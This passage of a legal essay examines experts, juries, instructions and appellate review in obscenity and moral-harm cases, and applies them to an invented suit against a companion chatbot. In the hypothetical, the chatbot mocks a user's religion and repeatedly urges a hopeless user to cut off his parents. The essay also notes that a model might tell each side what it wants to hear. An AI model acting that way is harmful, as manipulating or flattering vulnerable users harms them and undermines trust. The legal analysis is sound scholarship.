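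Testimony on professional custom falls under *Kumho*, since much of it rests on experience. An expert who relies on experience has to explain how it leads to the opinion and why it is a sufficient basis. An engineer could do that by naming the tests that developers ran when the conversations took place, how common each test was, and what it cost. The engineer could not simply say, "In my experience, responsible companies do this." Most people who know how the leading companies test their models have worked for one of them, so each side will accuse the other's witness of bias. Judges usually leave that dispute to cross-examination. An engineer can't help jurors judge the value of a chatbot's frankness about religion.

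### Why a prosecutor needs no expert on obscenity

Plaintiffs in complicated cases often lose if they have no expert. A patient who sues a surgeon, for example, usually needs another doctor to say what a careful surgeon would have done. Prosecutors in obscenity cases generally don't need an expert. In *Paris Adult Theatre*, the Atlanta cinema case, Chief Justice Warren Burger held that the state could show the films and rest its case. He reasoned that experts explain what jurors couldn't otherwise understand, and that jurors need no such help with obscenity. He added that experts in these cases had often made "a mockery" of expert testimony. He left open whether the state would need an expert if the material were aimed at a group so unusual that jurors' own experience would plainly be inadequate to judge it.

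Burger's argument works better for the parts of the test that depend on what a film shows, which jurors can see, than for those that depend on what their neighbours think of it. On the same day, in *Kaplan v. California*, Burger again held that the prosecution needed no expert, but said the defence should be free to call appropriate experts.

For this he cited Justice Felix Frankfurter's separate opinion in *Smith v. California* (1959). Eleazar Smith, a Los Angeles bookseller, had gone to jail over a novel under an ordinance that didn't require proof that he knew what was in it. The Supreme Court reversed the conviction because booksellers facing that risk would stock only the few books they had read. Frankfurter also objected that the trial judge had refused to hear witnesses on the community's literary and moral standards. He argued that jurors need such information because there is no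 external measure of obscenity, and the law tells them to apply contemporary standards, which people can know more or less about, rather than just their own taste. He concluded that the defendant had a constitutional right to inform jurors, whose own view of community standards would otherwise be "hit-or-miss".

Massachusetts gave defendants the most freedom to present expert testimony. In *Commonwealth v. United Books* (1983), its highest court held that trial judges should allow them "the broadest scope" for such testimony, and that it would review exclusions more closely than usual. The court wanted to be fair to both parties, since the prosecution didn't have to call an expert.

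Later that year the court applied this to a cinema company fined $5,000 over a film called *Oriental Blue*. The company's witness was Charles Blinderman, a Clark University professor who had taught a course on erotic art for five years. The trial judge let him testify about the film's artistic value but not about community standards. In *Commonwealth v. Dane Entertainment Services, Inc*, Chief Justice Hennessey (1983) ordered a new trial because Blinderman knew what erotic material was current in Massachusetts and had the background to draw conclusions from it. At the new trial he testified that the film wasn't offensive by the state's standards, but the jury convicted the company again. In a later *Commonwealth v. Dane Entertainment Services, Inc*, Justice Wilkins (1986) upheld that verdict. The judge had struck out one of Blinderman's answers, but the verdict stood because the answer only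 repeated what he had already said. Wilkins noted that comparisons with other films help a defendant only if there is evidence that the community accepts those films.

The court was lenient about experts' qualifications. Someone who has studied erotica for years probably knows less than a good pollster about what people in Worcester think of it. But without expert evidence the jurors would have to guess, and the second *Oriental Blue* jury was clearly able to disagree with a professor.

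If the man who regrets his role play argues that the scene was obscene, he could try reading it to the jury without calling an expert, as a prosecutor does. He would still need a psychiatrist to prove most psychological injuries. The company should be allowed an expert on community standards, even though Frankfurter's argument for such experts concerned criminal defendants. Plaintiffs in civil cases should be allowed one too, since either side may hold the minority view locally.

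### Whether ethicists know something jurors don't

Moral philosophers and theologians have testified in court, but the best-known examples were before a judge without a jury. In 1993 a Denver judge heard a challenge to a Colorado amendment that barred laws protecting gay people from discrimination. The philosophers Martha Nussbaum and John Finnis testified on opposite sides about how the Western tradition viewed homosexuality. Much of their dispute was about the meaning of one Greek word in Plato's *Laws*. In *Kitzmiller v. Dover* (2005), the theologian John Haught testified that "intelligent design", which a Pennsylvania school board wanted pupils to hear about, was an old religious argument. The judge relied on his testimony in ruling against the board.

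Nussbaum, Finnis and Haught mostly described what people have believed. The New Jersey Supreme Court used religious evidence in the same limited way in *In re Quinlan* (1976). Joseph Quinlan had asked to have his unconscious daughter's respirator removed, which Catholic teaching permitted. The justices considered that teaching only as evidence of his conscience and motives, and said it had no authority as civil law.

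Courts are less likely to admit experts who want to judge a company's morals. In the litigation over Rezulin, a diabetes drug withdrawn after patients suffered liver failure, the plaintiffs offered experts to say that the manufacturer had behaved unethically. Judge Lewis Kaplan excluded those opinions in 2004. He thought they reflected the witnesses' personal views more than any specialized knowledge, and that the company's ethics were irrelevant because the jurors had to decide whether it had broken the law.

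Professional codes are the main exception. Lawyers who sue other lawyers for malpractice routinely call experts on legal ethics, because the profession has written rules and a witness can say what they require. No profession has a written code on when to advise someone to leave a church. Even where written rules exist, some courts limit the testimony. Washington's supreme court held in *Hizey v. Carpenter* (1992) that an expert may rely on the ethics rules but mustn't mention them to the jury, which might otherwise treat a breach of the rules as malpractice.

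The philosopher Peter Singer made the classic case for ethical expertise in "Moral Experts" (1972). He argued that someone who understands moral concepts, knows the arguments and has time to gather the facts should reach sound conclusions more often than someone without these advantages. Courts accept that reasoning for wine tasters and handwriting examiners. It also applies to negligence cases, where jurors must make a moral judgment anyway, often in an afternoon and with no training. A good ethicist might notice that a juror's reason for condemning advice to leave a church would also apply to advice to leave a violent husband. Disagreement among ethicists need not disqualify them, since experts in other fields often disagree and are still accepted as experts.

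Singer was answering C. D. Broad, an earlier Cambridge philosopher who denied that moral philosophers have any special information about right and wrong. Later evidence partly supports Broad. In a 2020 survey by David Bourget and David Chalmers, academic philosophers split almost evenly among the three main families of ethical theory. Training in ethics ought to keep people from being swayed by the order in which they see moral puzzles, if it protects them from any error, but in 2012 Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman found that the order influenced philosophers' answers about as much as other people's.

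Under Rule 702, ethicists who disagree also differ from other experts who disagree. The woman's later pay slips could show which of two economists better forecast her lost wages, but no later event will show which of two ethicists was right about her church. A judge therefore can't find that either ethicist's method is more likely than not to give correct answers.

Believers have a further reason to object. About two-thirds of the philosophers in the 2020 survey leaned toward atheism, so courts that treated the profession as an authority would also be giving weight to its members' view of God. Courts would have trouble evaluating a theologian's opinion, because the First Amendment keeps judges from ruling on which theology is correct. Rule 610 also bars lawyers from using a witness's religious beliefs to attack or support his credibility, so the company's lawyer would have to be careful when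 cross-examining a priest whose whole opinion came from his faith.

Singer may well be right that some people reason better about ethics than others. But an ethicist offers reasons, and jurors can weigh reasons without knowing who thought of them. The woman's lawyer can make the point about the violent husband in closing, where jurors will treat it as one side's argument. A professor who made the same point from the witness stand would add only his authority, which nobody has been able to verify.

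Ethicists could be more useful to the judge than to the jury. Edward Imwinkelried, an evidence scholar, argued in "Expert Testimony by Ethicists" (2005) that Rule 702 covers facts the jury has to find, while a judge who is deciding what the law should be may consult ethicists freely. Whether a lost faith should ever count as a legal injury is a question about what the law should be. Philosophers and churches on every side could answer it in written briefs, and the judge would have to respond to them with reasons in a published opinion.

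### When the moral expert is a machine

A lawyer who can't call an ethicist might offer a chatbot's opinion instead. Suppose the woman's paralegal pastes the five-month transcript into an AI model from another company, asks whether the advice was wrong, and prints the answer. Rule 702 already applies to the opinion of a human expert who relies on that printout. It is less clear whether the rule applies when the paralegal presents the printout without an expert, and proposed Rule 707 is an attempt to fill that gap.

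The original proposal would have applied Rule 702's requirements to "machine-generated" evidence offered without an expert. Most commenters thought that phrase too broad. Some critics feared that the rule would encourage lawyers to do without human experts. The law professor Andrea Roth replied that "the status quo already allows this", according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*.

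In May 2026 the federal rules committee revised the draft but didn't send it forward. Judge Jesse Furman, the committee's chair, sets out the new text in his *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2026). The text covers "artificial intelligence" and requires advance notice to the other side. An expert would ordinarily have to explain how the system reliably produced its answer. If nobody can explain the process, the judge should usually exclude the result, but could admit it if an expert presents studies showing a low error rate.

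The proposal has since lost momentum. In early June, the committee above Furman's took no action and sent the draft back for more study, according to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimates that no version could take effect for more than three years. Furman's committee met again in Boston on October 15 and opened with a panel on faked recordings, according to Brinsa's *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (2026). Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project.

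A judge could exclude the paralegal's printout as unhelpful or unfairly prejudicial even without the new rule, and under the rule it would almost certainly fail. Under Furman's draft note, judges should check whether anyone has validated the system in circumstances like those of the case. A developer could show that its model answers 99 percent of easy moral questions correctly, such as whether one may torture a child for fun. That wouldn't validate its answers on leaving a church, because there is no agreed list of correct answers to compare them with. But a researcher can check a model's forecast of how a county's adults would answer against a real survey, as Arbel did with published studies.

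None of this would keep out the woman's conversation with the chatbot. Her lawyer offers the transcript to show what the chatbot told her, not to prove the advice was true, so nobody has to show that the chatbot was reliable.

Ontario may adopt rules on AI-generated evidence sooner than Washington. Wilbur (2026), in *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence*, reports that the province's rules committee has sent draft rules to the attorney general, with a revised text expected in November. The draft would let a judge require the side offering AI evidence to identify the system, its training data and the prompts, and to show that the result is valid. The committee is particularly worried about bias from unrepresentative samples and from discrimination that human rights law forbids.

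Justice Peter Lauwers, who chairs the committee, is also concerned about how lawyers word their questions. A model asked to compare a worker's *lack* of productivity with that of colleagues will give a different answer from one asked about productivity. Prompts may reveal a lawyer's strategy, so the draft doesn't automatically require anyone to disclose them. But a judge may refuse the evidence if the prompts stay secret.

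The wording of the question would matter even more in a moral dispute. The paralegal could ask whether it was wrong to turn a vulnerable woman against her parents, and the company's lawyer could ask whether it was wrong to support an adult who had doubts about her religion. Both would be asking about the same transcript, and a model that tends to agree with its user might answer yes to the paralegal and no to the lawyer.

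## Jury selection, instructions and review on appeal

After the experts testify, the moral question goes to a jury of six or twelve people who may already have an opinion on it. A jury that mostly shares the churchgoer's religion may react to her chatbot's advice very differently from one with no religious members. Courts try to control the influence of jurors' existing views by questioning them before the trial and instructing them during it, and appeals judges sometimes review the verdict.

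### The questions a judge refused to ask

In 1974 Jerry Lee Smith mailed sex magazines and two explicit films from Des Moines to post office boxes in two small Iowa towns. The customers were postal inspectors using false names. Smith had broken no Iowa law, because courts had invalidated the state's old obscenity statutes and a new one that took effect that July covered only material provided to minors. Federal prosecutors still charged him under the Comstock Act with seven counts of mailing obscene material.

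In the Supreme Court case *Smith v. United States* (1977), Smith's lawyer had proposed six questions for voir dire, the questioning of possible jurors before a trial. The judge asked a version of the first, about ties to organizations that want to ban obscene material. He refused to ask the other five, which were whether jurors knew the district's standards on sex and nudity, where they had learned them, what they thought the standards were, whether they had taken Iowa's laws into account, and what they thought those laws said.

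At trial, the prosecutors' only evidence of obscenity was the magazines and films themselves. Smith offered explicit material on sale in Des Moines and Davenport, some newspaper advertisements, and the Iowa statute. The judge told the jurors they could rely on their own knowledge of what the average person in the community thought. They convicted him on all seven counts, and he received a three-year prison sentence, with all but three months suspended.

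Smith's lawyer argued on appeal that a legislature speaks for its people, so Iowa's statute should settle what Iowans accept. One justice replied that lawyers in a case the day before had cited a poll in which most people in Illinois disagreed with one of their state's laws (*Jerry Lee Smith v. United States of America*, Supreme Court argument transcript, 1976).

The justices upheld the convictions five to four. Justice Harry Blackmun wrote that the Iowa statute was relevant evidence but didn't bind the jurors. Iowa might have left adults alone because its prosecutors had other priorities, or because legislators couldn't agree on a broader law. He thought asking jurors to describe community standards made no more sense than asking them to define "reasonableness". A judge could instead ask how long they had lived in the community, how involved they were in it, and which organizations they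 belonged to.

Blackmun had a point, since people can recognize unreasonable conduct without being able to define it. But jurors could have answered the question about where they had learned the standards without defining them. The prosecutors had offered no evidence of what Iowans accept, so the jurors relied on their own beliefs, which Smith had no way to test. If a pollster had testified that most Iowans condemn such films, she would have had to explain how she knew.

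### Stevens on what happens in the jury room

Justice John Paul Stevens dissented, writing that the mailings had offended nobody because the recipients had asked for them. He also doubted that jurors know the standards of any large city. One juror might have seen respectable people visiting the adult cinemas downtown and might conclude that the city tolerates anything, while another might judge by the magazine rack at a suburban drugstore.

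Stevens also expected jurors to influence each other. He cited experiments by the psychologist Solomon Asch in which people gave plainly wrong answers about the lengths of lines because everyone else in the room had. Stevens remarked that it is "more popular to be against sin than to be tolerant of it", so a juror who privately liked the material might keep quiet if the first people to speak condemned it.

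In his view, an appeals court can't correct this because the record doesn't show which standard the jurors applied. The material Smith bought locally was more explicit than what he had mailed, but the jurors could have decided that only a small minority of Iowans liked it.

Stevens was more willing to accept local standards in civil cases that protect people's surroundings, such as a dispute over erotic displays in a residential area. This would be little help to the man who regrets his explicit role play, because he requested the scene and read it in private.

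### Different facts from the same video

Stevens worried that jurors would judge the same material by different standards. Later experiments suggest that people's values can also affect what they think they saw.

In 2001 Victor Harris fled police near Atlanta who had caught him speeding. After about nine miles, Officer Timothy Scott rammed his car, and the crash left Harris paralysed. Harris sued over the use of force. In *Scott v. Harris* (2007), eight Supreme Court justices ended the suit without a trial because they thought no reasonable juror could watch the police video and doubt that Harris had endangered the public. They posted the video online. Stevens, again in dissent, thought the video supported Harris.

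Kahan, Hoffman and Braman (2009), in *Whose Eyes Are You Going to Believe?*, showed the video to about 1,350 American adults from an online panel. About three-quarters agreed that the danger justified ramming the car. African Americans, liberals and people with egalitarian values were less likely to agree. The researchers then used the answers to predict how people like four imaginary jurors would respond. Ron is a rich, conservative white man from Arizona, Bernie a liberal white professor, Linda a liberal Black woman with a modest income, and Pat the average American.

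| Share who would agree | Ron | Pat | Bernie | Linda |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harris put the public at great risk of death | 93% | 88% | 75% | 67% |
| Harris was more at fault than the police | 94% | 79% | 47% | 29% |
| The danger justified ramming him | 87% | 78% | 42% | 36% |

Kahan and colleagues thought the result in *Scott* might be defensible. But they objected to the justices' claim that only one view of the video was reasonable, because it dismissed the way a recognizable group of citizens saw the chase.

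The Volokh Conspiracy's *Whose Eyes Are You Going to Believe*, a blog post by someone who had worked on Scott's side of the case, objected that the survey question wasn't the one the Court decided. The justices had ruled that police may end a chase that threatens bystanders' lives, and most respondents of every type agreed that this chase did. The objection is strong if the first row of the table is all that matters. But the justices also discussed who was to blame, and two of them denied that they were adopting an automatic rule.

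The study is also limited because its participants watched alone and never deliberated. Race, politics, income and the other traits together explained only about 4 to 14 percent of the variation in their answers, so a lawyer who guesses jurors' opinions from their backgrounds will often be wrong.

*They Saw a Protest*, an experiment by Kahan, Hoffman and colleagues, is better evidence that values cause such disagreements. About 200 adults played jurors in a suit by protesters against the police who had broken up their demonstration. Half believed the protesters were outside a clinic to oppose abortion, and the rest believed they were outside a recruitment centre to oppose the military's ban on openly gay members. Both groups saw the same video. The Cultural Cognition Project explains that the researchers had edited it from footage of a demonstration around a visit by the Westboro Baptist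 Church.

People with opposing values who had heard the same story disagreed about whether the protesters had blocked pedestrians or screamed in their faces. So did people who shared values but had heard different stories. Since only the story differed between them, it must have affected what they reported. This is a problem for free speech law, which lets jurors punish threats and obstruction but not the message. The sizes of the gaps are uncertain because there were so few participants, and a real jury would also hear witnesses and deliberate.

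In a third experiment, reported in *How political partisanship can shape memories and perceptions of identical protest events*, Hennessey, Feinberg and Wilson (2021) showed people 87 seconds of footage from a Women's March. Trump supporters recalled more window-breaking and burning, although many of the events they recalled never happened. But people of all politics remembered the events that did happen about equally well, according to PsyPost's *political partisanship appears to have a surprisingly powerful influence*.

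A chatbot case has a transcript, which jurors can reread if they disagree about what the chatbot wrote. They may still disagree about whether it pressured or mocked the user. A devout juror may see pressure if the chatbot spent five months raising doubts about the user's church, while a secular juror may see it if the chatbot spent that time giving the user reasons to stay.

### What questioning reveals, and whom it removes

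During voir dire, lawyers in the churchgoer's suit could ask who has left a religion, whose children have, and who uses a chatbot for advice, but they would find it much harder to learn whether those experiences would change a juror's vote. Kahan and colleagues point out that people notice this kind of bias in others far more easily than in themselves, so most jurors will sincerely say that they can be fair. Some will also hide unpopular opinions, especially about sex, when they have to answer in front of strangers. A confidential questionnaire might draw out those opinions, but not biases that jurors don't know they have.

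If the questions reveal strong moral views, the lawyers will want to remove the people who hold them. Suppose 40 percent of a county thinks leaving a church is a grave wrong, 40 percent thinks religion mostly does harm, and 20 percent has no strong view. A judge who removes everyone in the first two groups leaves the decision to a fifth of the county, who may be the people who least understand what the woman gained or lost. Removing only one of those two groups would be worse, because it would nearly decide the case.

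The Supreme Court dealt with a similar problem in *Witherspoon v. Illinois* (1968). Prosecutors in a murder trial had removed nearly half the possible jurors for having qualms about the death penalty. The justices overturned the death sentence, and in later cases they allowed judges to remove only people whose views would substantially impair their work as jurors. By that standard, a devout woman could serve in the churchgoer's case even if she thinks the chatbot's advice was sinful, as long as she can still decide whether the company was careless.

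In a lesbian employee's discrimination suit against Missouri's prison department, the trial judge removed jurors who had called homosexuality a sin. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2024. Justice Samuel Alito agreed for procedural reasons, but he warned that courts might start treating people with traditional religious views as unfit for jury duty.

Lawyers can also strike a few jurors without giving a reason. They can't strike jurors because of their race or sex, but the Supreme Court hasn't decided whether they can strike them because of their religion. In a federal civil case each side normally gets three strikes, which is enough to remove a small minority. If 10 percent of the county holds a view and the lawyers choose 12 jurors from a group of 18, about 90 percent of such groups will include no more than three people who hold it, so a lawyer who can identify them can strike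 them all. If 30 percent of the county holds the view, only about 16 percent of groups will include so few.

### How often a minority view reaches the jury room

Even without strikes, chance keeps many views off a jury. If a share *s* of the county holds a view and a court picks *n* jurors at random, the probability that none of them holds it is

(1 − s)^n

The last column of the table matters in states where nine of the 12 jurors can return a civil verdict, so four must disagree to block it.

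| Share holding the view | None among 12 jurors | None among 6 jurors | At least 4 among 12 jurors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28% | 53% | 3% |
| 30% | 1.4% | 12% | 51% |

Blackmun used the 10 percent figures in *Ballew v. Georgia* (1978), another obscenity case, in which the Court held that five jurors are too few for a criminal trial.

Jurors with a minority view have little power if the others can outvote them. Criminal verdicts must be unanimous, and so must federal civil verdicts unless the parties agree otherwise. In California, which has the coordinated ChatGPT suits, nine of 12 jurors can decide a civil case. If 10 percent of people hold a view, 72 percent of twelve-person juries and 47 percent of six-person juries will include at least one person who holds it and could block a unanimous verdict. Under California's rule, blocking a verdict takes four jurors, and only 3 percent of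 twelve-person juries will include that many who hold the view.

Requiring unanimity also changes how jurors deliberate. Reid Hastie, Steven Penrod and Nancy Pennington ran 69 mock juries for *Inside the Jury* (1983). Juries that could decide by majority finished sooner, and members of small factions spoke less. But a juror who disagrees alone will find it hard to use the veto that unanimity gives her. If 10 percent of people hold a view, 38 percent of twelve-person juries will have exactly one member who holds it. She is in much the same position as Asch's participants, alone against a unanimous majority. Asch found that a single ally cut the majority's influence to about a quarter of what it had been.

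When a verdict must be unanimous, a minority of jurors can block a verdict for either side, and a deadlocked case usually ends in a settlement or a second trial. The churchgoer's lawyer therefore has a reason to stress conduct that secular and devout jurors can both condemn, such as months of flattery. The rule may also lead devout jurors to accept a small award in exchange for secular jurors' votes for the churchgoer.

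### Telling jurors to set their views aside

Justice Blackmun relied on jury instructions to keep jurors from using "their own subjective reactions". An appeals court can check what the instructions said, but not whether jurors followed them. Jurors in an obscenity case may be unable to follow them if, as Joseph Scott found, people's own standards shape what they believe about their neighbours' standards.

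Research on other jury instructions gives little reason for confidence that jurors would comply. Nancy Steblay and colleagues combined 48 studies in 2006 and found that inadmissible evidence still influenced mock jurors after a judge told them to ignore it, though less so when the judge explained why. The studies did not test whether jurors can set aside their moral views, which are probably harder to ignore.

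A more specific instruction may work better than telling jurors to be fair. In "Considering the Opposite" (1984), Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston gave students with strong opinions on the death penalty two studies with opposite results. The students tended to find the study that supported their side more convincing, and asking them to be fair and unbiased made no real difference. The bias largely disappeared when the researchers told them to ask themselves whether they would have judged each study the same way if it had found the opposite.

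A judge could tell the jurors in the churchgoer's case to imagine that the chatbot had used the same methods to keep her in the church, and to consider whether they would still call the company careless. This instruction is more demanding than an appeal to fairness, and it favors neither side's morality. The students were judging research rather than a defendant, so someone should test the instruction on mock juries first.

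### Separating the questions in the verdict

An ordinary verdict names the winner and any damages. In a special verdict, which federal judges and many state judges may require, the jurors instead answer separate written questions. In the churchgoer's case these might be:

1. Did the conversations cause or worsen her depression?
2. Did the company fail to take reasonable care in testing how its chatbot behaves over long conversations?
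3. How much did she lose in hospital bills and wages?
4. How much, if anything, do the jurors award for her separation from her religion?

The first and third questions are mostly factual. The second requires a judgment about care, but not about religion. The fourth contains the moral dispute, so a judge who decides that the law doesn't compensate a lost faith can strike out that award and keep the rest. With a general verdict, the judge might have to order a new trial because nobody could tell which harms the jurors had awarded her damages for.

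Separate jury answers can help judges on appeal, as they did in Jerry Falwell's suit against *Hustler*. The jurors had decided the libel claim separately, so the justices who reversed his award for distress knew that the jury hadn't treated the parody as a statement of fact. They couldn't have known this from a verdict that gave only a winner and a sum.

Asking jurors separate questions doesn't make their factual answers neutral. In Kahan's car chase survey, people with different values disagreed even about how dangerous the chase was. Jurors who know which answers help the side they favour can also fill in the form accordingly.

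In California, at least nine of the twelve jurors must agree on each question in a special verdict, but they need not be the same nine. If there are four questions, a different three jurors could dissent on each, and the plaintiff could win every question even though no juror accepted her whole case.

### When appeals judges look for themselves

Appeals courts normally defer to a jury's findings of fact, but in some free speech cases the judges examine the disputed material themselves. This is called independent appellate review.

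Billy Jenkins managed a cinema in Albany, Georgia. In January 1972 police seized his copy of *Carnal Knowledge*, a film about two men's sex lives from college to middle age. The film had played in 29 Georgia towns and appeared on many critics' lists of the ten best films of 1971. One of its stars, Ann-Margret, had an Oscar nomination. A jury watched the film and convicted Jenkins of distributing obscene material. He received a $750 fine and a year's probation. Georgia's supreme court upheld the conviction by four votes to three, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia.

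In *Jenkins v. Georgia* (1974), all nine Supreme Court justices voted to reverse a man's obscenity conviction for showing a film. Georgia had argued that obscenity was a question for the jury and that some evidence supported the jury's verdict. Justice William Rehnquist wrote that jurors don't have "unbridled discretion" to decide what is patently offensive. They couldn't convict someone for showing a woman's bare midriff, for example, even if they all agreed. The justices had watched the film, and Rehnquist reported that the camera doesn't focus on the actors' bodies during the sex scenes or show their genitals. The Court held that the film's occasional nudity wasn't enough to make it obscene.

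Justice William Brennan agreed with the result and thought it proved his earlier complaint that judges would have to look at one film after another.

*Jenkins* gives defendants only limited protection from a local jury. Rehnquist compared the film with the kinds of sexual conduct listed in *Miller*, which are a matter of law, and didn't second-guess the jurors on what people in Albany accept. This kind of review couldn't help Smith, whose films clearly showed such conduct. In Smith's case, Blackmun wrote that serious value is "particularly amenable" to appellate review, which makes sense because, as *Pope* later confirmed, that question doesn't depend on local opinion. An appeals court could therefore rule that a chatbot's sexual scene isn't obscene because it has literary merit or isn't explicit enough, but would probably defer to the jury on whether the community tolerates it.

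Appeals judges also review other speech verdicts independently. In *Bose v. Consumers Union* (1984), a dispute over a magazine's review of a loudspeaker, the Supreme Court held that appeals judges must decide for themselves whether the evidence proves actual malice. The Court also examined the whole record in *Snyder*, the funeral protest case. If a jury held a company liable for a chatbot's religious advice, the appeals judges would read the transcript and decide whether the verdict punished an opinion, which would be easier if the jurors had answered separate questions.

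This is an improvement only if judges are less swayed by their own values than jurors are. Kahan, Hoffman and colleagues, in *"Ideology" or "Situation Sense"?*, gave legal problems to 253 sitting judges and 800 members of the public. Values divided both groups on issues such as climate change, but when they interpreted statutes, only the public's answers followed their values. This suggests that judges can set their values aside on questions that legal training covers, such as whether a scene falls within *Miller*'s list. It is weaker evidence that they can do so when deciding whether a story has artistic value or a chatbot was cruel. The car chase case is another reason for doubt, because eight justices were certain that no reasonable person could see the chase as Stevens did.

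Independent review also mainly protects the side claiming a right to speak. A company that loses before a devout jury can ask the appeals judges to read the transcript afresh, but a devout woman who loses before a secular jury usually can't. In federal court, the Seventh Amendment also limits how far any judge may re-examine the facts her jury found.

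## One disputed conversation tried under each test

Joel Friesen, the company he sues, the two surveys in his case and all the sums of money are invented. The jury instructions are real, and most come from the Judicial Council of California, which writes the state's model instructions (CACI for civil cases, CALCRIM for criminal ones).

### The complaint

Joel is 19 and lives with his devout parents in an inland California county. For four months he talks every night to a companion chatbot, which its maker advertises as a friend or partner. The chatbot writes explicit role play, always at his request. It mocks his faith and calls prayer a chat with the ceiling. After he mentions feeling hopeless, it advises him 23 times to stop speaking to his parents. He moves out, spends nine days in hospital with severe depression and loses his warehouse job. He and his parents no longer speak.

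He sues for negligence, outrage and defective design, and wants damages for the depression and the estrangement. The company replies that the First Amendment protects everything its chatbot wrote. A real judge would probably strike out the complaint about mockery before trial, since ridicule of religion is protected opinion, but this example assumes that all three kinds of passage go to trial.

Each side pays for a survey in which adults read one of the scenes and say whether it is acceptable for a company to provide it to an adult who asks. Joel's pollster finds that 62 percent of adults in the county think it is unacceptable, while the company's pollster finds that 38 percent of adults nationwide do. Neither survey covers the mockery or the advice.

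### Whether the role play was obscene

Joel argues that the scenes were obscene. If they were, the company would have no First Amendment defence for them. His judge could adapt the Judicial Council of California's *CALCRIM No. 1142. Distributing or Intending to Distribute Obscene Material* (2025). It rewords *Miller*'s three questions more plainly, with changes such as "obviously offensive" for "patently offensive", and jurors judge prurient interest by the standards of an average adult in the state. The jurors would read the scenes and hear from both pollsters, and perhaps from a novelist about the scenes' value. The mockery and the advice can't be obscene because they don't describe sexual conduct.

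The answer on the role play depends mainly on which community the judge chooses. The available rules come from criminal law, and they conflict.

| Community | Where jurors use it | Survey result | Likely view of the scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| County | Massachusetts state courts | 62% call them unacceptable | Offensive |
| State | California state courts | No survey | Unknown |
| Nation | Federal internet cases in the western states | 38% call them unacceptable | Not offensive |

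Massachusetts judges once rejected a Boston poll because it didn't represent the whole state, but the state's later model instruction, *Disseminating Obscene Matter; Possessing Obscene Matter to Disseminate* (2009), refers to "an average citizen of this county". Under that wording, Joel's survey is the relevant one. The company would prefer the national standard that Judge Betty Fletcher (2009) adopted for the internet in *United States v. Kilbride*. Prosecutors in that case called eight people from around the country who had complained about the emails, and cited more than 662,000 complaints to a federal agency. The company could fairly argue that its survey is better evidence than complaints, because people who don't mind an email have no reason to complain.

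A California jury may consider local standards but can't treat them as the state's, so Joel would need a third, statewide survey. Even in the county, 62 percent may not be enough, because "unacceptable" is milder than "obviously offensive". If one in five of the people who objected did so only mildly, 49.6 percent would have found the scenes obviously offensive.

Massachusetts jurors must acquit if they can't determine the average adult's views. A civil judge could sensibly adapt that rule by deciding the issue against the plaintiff when the community has no clear view. California's jury instruction has no such rule. It describes the average adult as an imaginary person who represents both religious and nonreligious people, which doesn't help when the two groups disagree.

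The surveys may also confuse jurors, because judges who use California's model instructions warn them not to let "public opinion" influence their verdict (Judicial Council of California, 2026). The warning is presumably about outside pressure, but the judge would have to explain why a poll is different. A California civil verdict needs nine of twelve votes. If jurors were randomly chosen residents who ignored the surveys and voted their own opinions, about 27 percent of juries would have enough votes to condemn the scenes, 1 percent would have enough to accept them, and 72 percent would have too few for either.

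### What harm each passage did

If the judge borrowed Canada's harm test to narrow liability, she would ask jurors whether each kind of passage seriously injured an interest that the law already protects. Joel's psychiatrist and one for the company would testify. The surveys would be irrelevant, whether 62 or 38 percent of people disapproved.

The mockery would fail this test unless Joel could show that it did more than offend him. The role play would probably fail too, because he asked for it and his psychiatrist would have to show that it helped cause his illness. If she traced the illness to his shame about the scenes, the jurors would have to decide whether to count suffering that depends on a plaintiff's religious beliefs. The advice is the strongest part of his case, because he had told the chatbot he felt hopeless and it kept urging him to cut off the people he lived with.

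Separating the effects of the three passages is the hardest step, because all three appeared on the same nights and Joel has only one illness. Jurors would probably fill gaps in the evidence with inference, as Jochelson and Gacek found that Canadian judges do. A juror disgusted by the role play may infer that it caused the harm.

### Whether the company was careless

In a negligence claim, the judge must first decide that the company owed Joel a duty to avoid causing him emotional harm, which is far from certain. If she does, jurors would compare the company with a reasonably careful designer. Under the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1221. Negligence* (2024), they would balance what the company knew or should have known about the likelihood and severity of harm against the burden of safety measures. Engineers would testify about how other developers test long conversations, and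 the company's employees would testify about any warnings they had received.

Under another instruction in the July revision, a negligent company would still be responsible for Joel's depression even if some other person or condition, such as an old quarrel with his parents, was also a substantial factor in causing it. The company could use the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 405. Comparative Fault of Plaintiff* (2026) to argue that Joel was careless too, and the judge would reduce his damages by the share of responsibility the jurors gave him.

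A real jury recently answered similar questions about Instagram and YouTube. A 20-year-old woman, known in court as K.G.M., said the platforms had addicted her as a child and worsened her mental health. On the Los Angeles Superior Court's *Verdict Form — Meta* (2026), jurors found that Meta was negligent "in the design or operation of Instagram" and that this was a substantial factor in harming her, and they gave the same answers about YouTube on a companion form. Huamani and Ortutay report in *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable in landmark social media addiction trial* that the jurors deliberated for more than 40 hours. MLex reports that they split 10 to 2 and awarded $3 million, plus the same amount in punitive damages. These negligence findings concerned the platforms' design and operation, so the jurors didn't have to decide whether any post was immoral.

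Joel's lawyer would want similar questions. Joel would probably lose on the role play, because an adult asked for it, and on the mockery, because a careful company may let its chatbot be rude about religion. He would have a good chance of winning on the advice if the company never tested how its chatbot treats lonely users over several months.

If jurors think a reasonable company does what most people approve of, they could find the company careless in allowing the role play by the county survey but not by the national one. The judge could exclude both surveys as irrelevant to the risk of harm, but she can't make jurors forget what they know about their county. The word "severity" is the hardest to apply, because the parties would again dispute how to value a lost religion.

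### Whether the conduct was outrageous

Jurors deciding the outrage claim would use the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1602. Intentional Infliction of Emotional Distress* (2025), which closely follows the *Restatement*. They would hear from Joel's psychiatrist and read the company's internal messages, which might show whether it knew he was vulnerable.

The county and national surveys lead to the same result here. The role play is acceptable to 38 percent of the county and 62 percent of the nation, and either share is too large for the conduct to be beyond *all* bounds of decency. The mockery is closer to hurt feelings, which the instruction excludes. Only the advice could plausibly meet this test, because the chatbot acted as a close friend and Joel had told it he felt hopeless.

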